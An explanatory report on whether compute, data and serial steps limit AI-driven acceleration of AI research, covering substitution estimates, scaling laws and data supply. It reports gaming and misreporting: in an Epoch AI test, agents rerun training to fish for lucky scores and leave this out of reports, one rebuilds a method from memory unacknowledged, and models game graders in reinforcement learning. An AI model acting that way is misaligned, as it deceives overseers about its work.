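| All, with a different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

According to the first model, companies replace one input with the other very readily. An elasticity of 2.58 means that if the price of compute halves relative to wages, they use about six times as much compute per employee. According to the second model, they hardly replace one with the other at all. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimates in the last column are all statistically compatible with zero.

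Both models cover the same history, a decade in which operations became much cheaper relative to wages and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. When an input gets cheaper and its share of spending still rises, buyers must be substituting it for something else. But training runs grew faster than operations got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on these experiments even as they became more expensive, which suggests that companies had no substitute for them. The estimate of σ therefore depends on whether researchers need a certain number of operations or a certain number of near-frontier experiments.

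Whitfill and Wu see an argument for the second model. If the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but it changed completely. However, the data for the second model are weaker. Companies do not publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it is always a third of training compute, the ratio in press reports about OpenAI's 2024 spending. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute, which implies a ratio of experiment to training compute of 9 to 1, or 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu assume.

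If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimates would not be affected, because the calculation uses logarithms and a constant factor drops out. But a ratio that changed over the decade could bias both estimates. The second model is more exposed, because it is meant to measure the effect of the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, and a fixed ratio implies that this number never changed. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The second model explains 98 percent of the variation in the data, but some of that fit comes from having the same figures for training compute on both sides of the equation.

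The first model's results are also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every variation, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the threshold. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

### The case that compute is a weak bottleneck

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, Epoch AI used one study's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that if AI research is similar, software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that compute bottlenecks are one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion, but he thinks figures from the rest of the economy overstate them.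 Those figures would cap AI progress at between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

Some of Davidson's reasons concern the estimates of σ. Economists usually estimate it where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while automated research could raise labour a millionfold relative to compute. Most estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies reorganise to suit the inputs they have, and σ comes out closer to 1. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks rather than decades.

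Gundlach's team found that the most valuable inventions in AI give most of their benefit at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues mention that researchers may have found inventions of this kind because their companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have reason to look for inventions that help at smaller scale, which would support the view that more research effort can replace computing.

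Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers about two imaginary companies, one where every researcher is as good as the current median employee and one where they all match the current best. Their median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast at the second. If that is right, better researchers alone could produce as large a gain as the ceiling at σ = 0.71 allows for unlimited labour.

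He also argues that experiments come to need less computing. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then double together, so effort doubles whatever the value of σ. In that case the toy company speeds up just as it did when its researchers ran no experiments.

A sceptic can answer that researchers need tests close in size to the newest AI models. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms do not make more such tests possible, because they improve the final run and the test by the same factor. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He also notes that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet this has not slowed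 algorithmic progress.

That history supports his argument less well given what has happened since he wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic have released leading models without especially large training runs, while their research compute grew quickly. Both companies could probably run more tests near the size of their newest models than before, even though Anthropic used part of its extra compute to run Claude for its staff. The rapid progress of 2026 is therefore poor evidence that laboratories don't need such tests.

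Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, because it would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make progress ten times as fast as today's staff do. He has some doubts even about a ceiling of 30, and concludes that σ for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement on talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as stopping bad experiments early or improving every part of the software. Other researchers have different intuitions. Four of Forethought's five interviewees expected a speedup of only about threefold or less, at least for a time.

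A reader of Davidson's note proposed a thought experiment that supports him. A company has all of OpenAI's chips, but its staff think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. It would surely make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. By the same reasoning, a company whose staff think ten times faster and all match OpenAI's best should progress perhaps ten times as fast. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the level of the people OpenAI employs now.

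Davidson found this thought experiment persuasive but not decisive. The slow researchers could not keep their chips busy, so labour would be the bottleneck at the imaginary company. Real researchers ask for more chips all the time, so compute may be close to becoming a bottleneck for them. The formula also predicts a larger effect from slowing researchers down than from speeding them up. At σ = 0.71 with equal weights, making the staff ten times slower cuts progress to about a quarter, while making them ten times faster raises it only 2.4-fold. The thought experiment counts against low values of σ only if progress is more likely to slow tenfold than fourfold, and nobody has measured the slowdown.

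The same reader pointed out that experiment compute has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour has grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their money on compute, but that share has grown. Defenders of the compute bottleneck can again reply that the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown in this way, so this argument is subject to the same uncertainty as Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

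Davidson lists his reasons roughly from least to most important, and the last is that researchers can keep improving AI even if limited compute blocks some of the ways to do it. Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, need few large experiments, and a company can choose whichever approach needs the least compute. This makes a complete stop in progress unlikely, though the approaches that need little compute may also improve AI less.

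Davidson puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defines it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year without new hardware. If algorithmic efficiency rises threefold to tenfold a year, as most estimates suggest, a gain of that size would normally take five to ten years.

He expects compute to matter little while labour grows up to a thousandfold, and to matter much more after that. The first part seems too optimistic. If labour and compute have equal weights, a thousand times the labour raises effort 32-fold at σ = 1 but only tenfold at σ = 0.83, the lower end of his preferred range. Epoch AI's position had nevertheless come to resemble his by 2026, when it found no bottleneck clearly strong enough to rule out very rapid improvement.

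### Measuring the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask, without using σ, how much a better model helps to build the next one. They measure a model's ability in points on Epoch AI's capability index. They estimate from the relation between the index and training compute that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so gaining one point takes a roughly 15 percent increase in efficiency.

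They then estimate how much research it takes to get that gain. By the estimate they use, efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and AI companies' staff and compute have grown at about the same rate. A given percentage increase in research effort has therefore produced roughly the same percentage increase in efficiency. So progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point makes the company's research at least 15 percent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

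The best available measure of the real effect is lower. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

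The threshold depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, which is one of the least certain numbers in the debate. Putting other estimates into the same calculation gives these results:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15 percent |
| 6-fold | 9 percent |
| 10-fold | 7 percent |

If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the reported 9 percent per point is at the threshold, and if efficiency rises tenfold, acceleration was already self-sustaining. But 9 percent is probably too high, because it is based on a fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a twofold gain would be about 4 percent per point.

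Making staff more productive also does not give them more chips. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is 1, even a true fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point. So whichever estimate of efficiency is right, the feedback from AI to AI research between early 2025 and mid-2026 was probably too weak on average to sustain an acceleration.

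An average can hide a rising trend. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by AI systems writing code had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out that the loop will soon become strong enough. METR's November study of Anthropic found that progress there had sped up.

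In another recent model, progress can accelerate even though σ is below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61, so the human tasks limit total research effort. But AI takes over more of them as its time horizon grows. The time horizon, a measure from METR, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Each time it doubles, AI takes over about 60 percent of the work left for people. This keeps raising the limit on research effort, so progress can accelerate without end if AI also becomes efficient enough to do all the new work on the same chips.

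Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of them. The ranges only reflect how much the estimates disagree, so Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a forecast. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45 percent of the variation in the outcome and uncertainty about σ for 2 percent, which might suggest that the argument over substitution hardly matters.

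But Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and deliberately leaves out the compute for their experiments, which need chips even when an AI system designs them. The model also counts only staff when measuring growth in research inputs. On that basis, the ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 1.07. Compute has grown faster than staff, so including it with a weight of two thirds would push the ratio below 1, which is too low for acceleration to sustain itself.

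### What AI agents do with ample computing

All these models assume that AI systems can replace human researchers, or will gradually do so. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of whether they can. Epoch AI asked two AI agents to invent a training method, and compared the results with a method that people published after the agents' training data ended. In the human method, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

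GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after equal training time, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both agents also used some of their chip time to make their results look better. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol's report did not mention them. A laboratory using such agents would have to check everything they produced, which would take up some of the human labour they were meant to save.

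Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not reach the paper's score even when Epoch AI gave it the original paper. These agents had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

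So a lack of research skill limited these agents before a lack of chips did. The test is weak evidence about σ, because it measures how much useful labour an agent supplies rather than how well labour replaces compute. It also covers only one invention, and Epoch AI notes that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier.

Agents do much better when the goal is to speed up existing code. Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) describes an AI system that rewrote a small program used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, and made it more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the task said that the system's strategy resembled that of the best human programmers, but was better executed. By contrast, the Muon optimizer, which cut the speedrun's training time by 21 percent in one step, came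 from a person's original research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that most benchmarks of AI research contain only narrow tasks with easily checked results, so high scores on them are weaker evidence of ability in research as a whole.

AI's uneven skills can also create a bottleneck. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI agents cut the compute for the first step to almost nothing. Training then uses about half as much compute as before, and further work on the first step saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce growth spurts, in which AI speeds up progress until the parts it cannot improve use most of the compute.

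METR describes a similar limit in terms of money. Agents now achieve more than people for the same cost when research budgets are small, but less when budgets are large, because agents run out of useful ideas sooner. METR expects this difference to disappear eventually, and companies could then buy research labour from agents in any quantity. It would also become easier to measure σ, because a laboratory could give its teams random amounts of AI labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment as a cheaper alternative to one with human staff.

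## Whether training data is running out

Developers pretrain models on trillions of words, mostly from the public web, after filtering out duplicates and junk. The later stages of training use far less data, consisting of example answers, human ratings and graded tasks, but people have to produce much of it. Since 2022 researchers have warned that text for pretraining could run out within a few years. It had not run out by late 2026, and the more pressing shortage is now in the later stages, which depend on good tasks and on people who can judge the results.

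### Why larger models need more text

Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English a token averages about 0.8 words. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

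- *L* is the model's error in predicting text.
- *N* is the number of parameters.
- *D* is the number of tokens in training.
- *E* is the error that even an ideal model would make, because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from the training runs.

A larger model reduces the error due to limited model size, but the error due to limited training text stays the same until the model gets more text. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of text, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to train a larger model on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in proportion, and the usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens for every parameter.

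They tested this against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one per parameter. With roughly the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (6 × 70 billion parameters × 1.4 trillion tokens is about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations). Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

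Under the 20-token rule, the model and the text both grow with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute calls for ten times the text:

| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 9.1 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 20 trillion | 410 trillion |

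Many developers use even more text than this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the 20-token rule gives the lowest error only for a fixed training budget. A company with many customers also pays to run the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) describes a developer who expects a 30-billion-parameter model to process 10 trillion tokens for its users. The developer could cut total compute by 28 percent by instead training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text.

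### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of a shortage. In the first version, they expected developers to exhaust high-quality English text by 2024. In a later version, with figures for 2024, they give a range of dates for when public text of all kinds would run out.

"Will we run out of data?" estimates that the web pages indexed by Google contain about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The calculation assumes that the index covers about 250 billion pages, that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes about 4 bytes. Those figures give about 440 trillion tokens, and allowing for the uncertainty in each raises the estimate to 510 trillion. As a check, the paper also estimates how much the world's internet users write,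 which gives 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach.

Much of this text is too poor to help a model. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of it, and could train on the good part several times. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens, used four times, comes to about 400 trillion, close to the supply in their forecast. The largest datasets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a 10-trillion-token dataset would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The forecast's median date for using up the supply was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. Training smaller models on extra text would bring that date forward by about a year.

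The forecast was about text, and Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably find ways to keep improving their models without more of it. They mention that in 2023 Amodei put the chance that a lack of data would stall AI's growth at 10 percent. In January 2025 Elon Musk said that AI companies had already exhausted the data humans had made, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune. His claim seems to conflict with the estimates above unless he meant only the best text.

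By the end of 2026 the leading companies had probably used a modest part of the available text. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even if all of those operations went to pretraining, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would require at most 18 trillion tokens. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the maximum would be about 41 trillion, roughly a tenth of the 400 trillion in the forecast. Villalobos and colleagues had expected training runs to reach 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations by the time text ran out. If pretraining runs stay near their present size, text will not run out by 2028.

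Training data can be scarce in particular areas even when the total is large. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as areas with shortages. The web also contains little of the movement data that robots need.

Finding more human text would not help for long. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that text on the web grows by 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens, but using them would seriously breach privacy and would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, because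 demand was growing so fast.

### Learning more from the same text

Training is data-constrained when a developer has more compute than it can use well on the available text. The Chinchilla formula does not help in this case because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, it counts a trillion repeated tokens the same as a trillion new ones.

The simplest remedy is to train on the text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to see how quickly repeated text loses its value. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its error was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the same model trained on 178 billion different tokens. They concluded that *U* tokens, repeated *R* times after the first pass, are worth

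*U* + 15*U*(1 − e<sup>−*R*/15</sup>)

new tokens. For 1 trillion tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Passes through the text | Tokens processed | Worth in new tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion |
| No limit | no limit | 16 trillion |

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" found that adding computer code to the training text could double the effective supply of data, even when the models were tested only on ordinary language.

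The lower rows of the table are too optimistic because Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs in which error began to rise from their fit. Kim and colleagues also saw error rise when they trained large models on just 200 million tokens. After too many passes the models overfitted, meaning they memorised the training text and got worse at predicting other text.

Kim's team found that much stronger weight decay prevents this. Weight decay is an ordinary technique that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions, since each model learns somewhat different things. By extending their curves to unlimited compute, they estimated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text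 to match this combined approach. For an ensemble of five models that they actually trained, the figure was 3.75 times. A single small model trained on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage, so the final model need not take much computing to run.

In a more practical test, they gave an existing model further training in mathematics. Eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, together averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The comparison slightly favors the ensemble because the single copy used older settings. About half of the improvement on the 4 billion tokens came from better settings and repeated passes, which a developer with more data could also use.

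These methods use a lot of compute. If each of the five models was trained for 16 passes over its 200 million tokens, as the team's own rule suggests, training all five took about 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute that the 20-token rule would call for with the same amount of text. Applying the same methods to 18 trillion tokens would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, so a frontier laboratory has enough compute only for the less demanding parts, such as stronger weight decay and a few more passes.

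Researchers disagree about how to use the spare compute. Muennighoff's team advised putting more of it into extra passes over the data than into a larger model. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, find that beyond some point further passes do harm and a larger model is the better choice. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, includes the price of data and finds that as it rises, a developer should buy less data and repeat it more. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), an attempt to predict how much a developer gains from training past the usual stopping point, reports diminishing returns to the extra compute.

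### Text that models write

AI systems can produce text faster than people do. OpenAI's models reportedly wrote about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues note that this is close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training datasets. Quantity is therefore no obstacle, but researchers worry about *model collapse*. A model trained on another model's output learns common patterns well but rare ones badly. If its own output is then used to train the next model, more of the rare patterns are lost each time. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that a model can stop improving as its dataset grows if as little as 0.1 percent of the data is synthetic.

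Experiments have been more encouraging than the theory. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of training on synthetic text does not necessarily harm a large model, and that the right kind, mixed with natural text, can help substantially. Training on textbook-style synthetic text, however, did show signs of collapse. Kim and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of real text and text from an equally large "teacher" model, and it did better than the teacher. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) instead tested having a model rephrase real documents or add to them. This improved results even when combined with an ensemble, while the teacher method did not.

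All the successful cases kept human text in the training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends that developers always do so, and suggests limiting the synthetic share to 30 to 50 percent for models that follow instructions and to at most 10 percent for medical, legal or financial reasoning. These limits are rules of thumb. There is also more evidence about a single round of training than about many generations of models that learn from one another, where theory predicts the worst damage.

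*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use compute to generate training data without human text. It starts with two untrained networks. One writes short programs in a very simple programming language, a computer runs them, and the other learns to predict the output. The first network earns a reward when a program's output builds on what the second has recently been learning. Rewarding difficulty alone would not work, because random output is the hardest to predict and the second network would learn nothing from it.

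The second network's error in predicting real text, images, speech and music fell steadily as the team used more compute, although neither network had trained on any of these. The error fell much more slowly with programs picked at random. Cowsik and colleagues call this a proof of concept and suggest that the network learns general patterns such as copying and recursion. It has no way to learn facts about the world, such as the names of cities, so the method could at most reduce the amount of human text a model needs.

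### Tasks that a computer can check

Text that a model writes is more useful for training if something outside the model can check which parts are right. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, and these attempts serve as the data. With enough compute, a developer can generate as many as it likes.

The method first worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with the correct one or run the code against tests. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's o1, which was made from GPT-4o, improved on it most in such fields. The data company Scale AI said in February 2026 that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

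Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers about what this kind of training requires. A model practises in an *environment*, such as a copy of a company's code, a spreadsheet program or an imitation of Airbnb's website. Each task has an instruction, such as to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat on certain dates, and a grader that checks the result.

A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because training works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73 percent chance of including a success. Once the rate reaches about 70 percent, a developer may discard the task. The same web pages can help train successive generations of models, but tasks stop being useful as models improve and have to be replaced with harder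 ones.

The grader is often the most difficult part to build. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the work, such as looking up the solution or reading a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Preventing this takes many rounds of corrections. Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company in this business, that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each task. A cheap task with a bad grader can therefore waste more money than it saves.

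### Expert judgement and long tasks

Plenty of valuable work has no answer that a computer can check. Several programs may pass the same tests even though one is much better designed. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer who wants a model to make better slides. A supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint, then hires consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the model's attempts. The quality of the training is limited by the experts' criteria and the grader's ability to apply them.

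Records of long tasks are scarce too. The web has many finished programs and reports, but few records of the weeks of false starts behind them. Suppliers therefore pay large sums for companies' private code archives, which contain old bugs and the engineers' fixes. Some now build environments with all the tools a software team uses, so that a model can practise a whole job. This practice takes a lot of computing. If one attempt takes an agent eight hours, 64 attempts take 512 hours of computing and may yield only one success to learn from.

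A sizeable industry now supplies all this. Scale AI's revenue passed $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, before Meta absorbed most of the company. Older suppliers of human ratings, such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, now also sell environments, as do many start-ups. One of the start-ups, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Some developers build environments themselves to save money and keep their plans secret.

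Interviewees told Barber and Denain that contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack perhaps $300,000. An exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a shared one, which lets the supplier sell the same product again. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, for example, advertises ready-made environments from the experts who serve frontier laboratories.

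ChinaTalk estimates that American companies also sell Chinese developers about half a billion dollars' worth of data, some of it in the form of environments. One supplier, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annualized revenue from Chinese customers. Chinese developers avoid wasting scarce compute on bad data by buying products that American laboratories have already found useful.

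In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, and training on them would take roughly $1 billion to $12 billion of compute. Even so, spending on data is much smaller than spending on chips. OpenAI alone expected to spend around $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026.

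The interviews suggest that suppliers cannot turn more money into good tasks quickly enough, so the difference may not mean that data is the lesser problem. Several people named quality control as the main obstacle to growth. Suppliers can find experts fairly easily, but they struggle to manage them, check their work, and make sure their answers don't come from a chatbot. One founder said their company could earn more if it produced tasks faster at the required quality.

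### Whether compute can buy data

Some researchers think data will limit AI more than chips will. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* argues that web text grows by about the same amount every year while computing power multiplies, so only data can be the bottleneck in the long run. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, adds that much of what forecasters call better algorithms is really better data.

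An experiment from the Dwarkesh Podcast supports the second point. It compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in open datasets, and found that better data explained most of the progress in pretraining. In 2019 a typical open dataset held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 developers drew on the whole web and used trained filters to select the pages most likely to improve a model. The write-up warns that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. The experiment was also small, and Gundlach's team found that small runs don't reveal the inventions that help only at scale.

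If better data did produce most of the gains, those gains may be hard to repeat. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text probably gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for the later stages of training, since developers are only beginning to learn how to build environments and AI systems could help design them. They also cite the opposite view, that most past improvements in algorithms let models learn more from each token. If so, further progress in algorithms would ease a data shortage.

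Compute can substitute for data more fully where a model's output can be checked automatically. It already does so in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily tell a model's good attempts from its bad ones. With ordinary text, a developer can make up for some of the missing data by using far more compute. Where only an expert can recognise a good answer, the expert's time limits how much a model can learn from its attempts, however many it produces.

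Developers could escape that limit if practice on tasks with checkable answers also made models better at other tasks. Cotra and Narayanan both named this as a test in their debate. The evidence so far is mixed. Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's work on environments, told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some transfer, but also "fundamental limitations". One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that training on mathematics does not carry over especially well to other skills.

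A more radical solution would be a model that needs far fewer examples. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes two companies trying to build one. Flapping Airplanes, which has raised $180 million, estimates that people need 100,000 to a million times less data to learn than current models do. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, aims to cut the data needed a hundredfold. Neither had a product when the article appeared in January 2026. A hundredfold reduction would let a model learn from 100 expert examples what now takes 10,000, and a company could have its best people check every one.

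## Steps that take time however many resources there are

Even a company with plenty of chips, data and researchers has to wait for the results of its experiments before it can start a training run that depends on them, and it has to train a model before it can test it. A *serial step* is one that must wait for the result of an earlier step. Extra chips and staff let a company do more things at once, but they do much less to shorten a chain of serial steps.

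### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days. Researchers spend 80 of them planning, writing code and studying results, and 20 waiting for a model to train. AI then speeds up the researchers' work.

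| Speed of the researchers' part | Length of the cycle | Speed of the whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 days | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 28 days | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 20.8 days | 4.8 times |
| No limit | 20 days | 5 times |

Once the researchers' part is ten times as fast, waiting takes up 20 days of the 28-day cycle. Cutting the wait to 10 days would then make the cycle 5.6 times as fast as it was originally. Even infinitely fast researchers could not achieve that speedup if the wait stayed at 20 days.

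The law limits how many cycles a company can finish in a year, but not how much it learns from each one. Researchers who think ten times as fast can use the 20 days to plan a better experiment next. The law also assumes that each cycle contains the same mix of work, although people usually do more of the tasks that have become faster.

### How long the steps take

Training changes a network's parameters in a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the last. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, or roughly 235,000 updates in a row. The training took just under two months on 2,048 chips, or about 20 seconds per update.

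A developer with more chips can divide each batch among them, so that each update takes less time. But the chips must combine their results before the next update can begin, and the more chips there are, the more of their time goes on exchanging data. The developer can instead use larger batches and make fewer updates. Researchers at OpenAI, among them Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, who both later moved to Anthropic, measured this trade-off in 2018. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change, but above a certain critical size the estimate is already good and more text hardly improves it. Their formula gives these results:

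| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Updates needed, relative to the minimum | Text processed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times | 1.1 | 11 |

Increasing the batch size to ten times the critical batch size uses 5.5 times as much compute as training at the critical size, but cuts the number of updates by less than half. The critical size rises as a model improves, so large runs can use more chips than small ones, but training still needs a minimum number of updates at any batch size.

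Pretraining has probably become shorter for some frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an amount that 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would complete in about a month. Companies rarely publish the real durations, and they can use better methods to train a stronger model in the same time rather than an equally strong one in less time.

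Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes a version of its model in which a company spends some of its efficiency gains on shorter training runs. The main conclusion is still that progress in the year after AI fully automates AI research could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years, and might be more than ten times as fast. Progress 30 times as fast would require a new kind of AI. The forecast assumes that nobody pauses for safety work or to let people understand what the AI systems have done.

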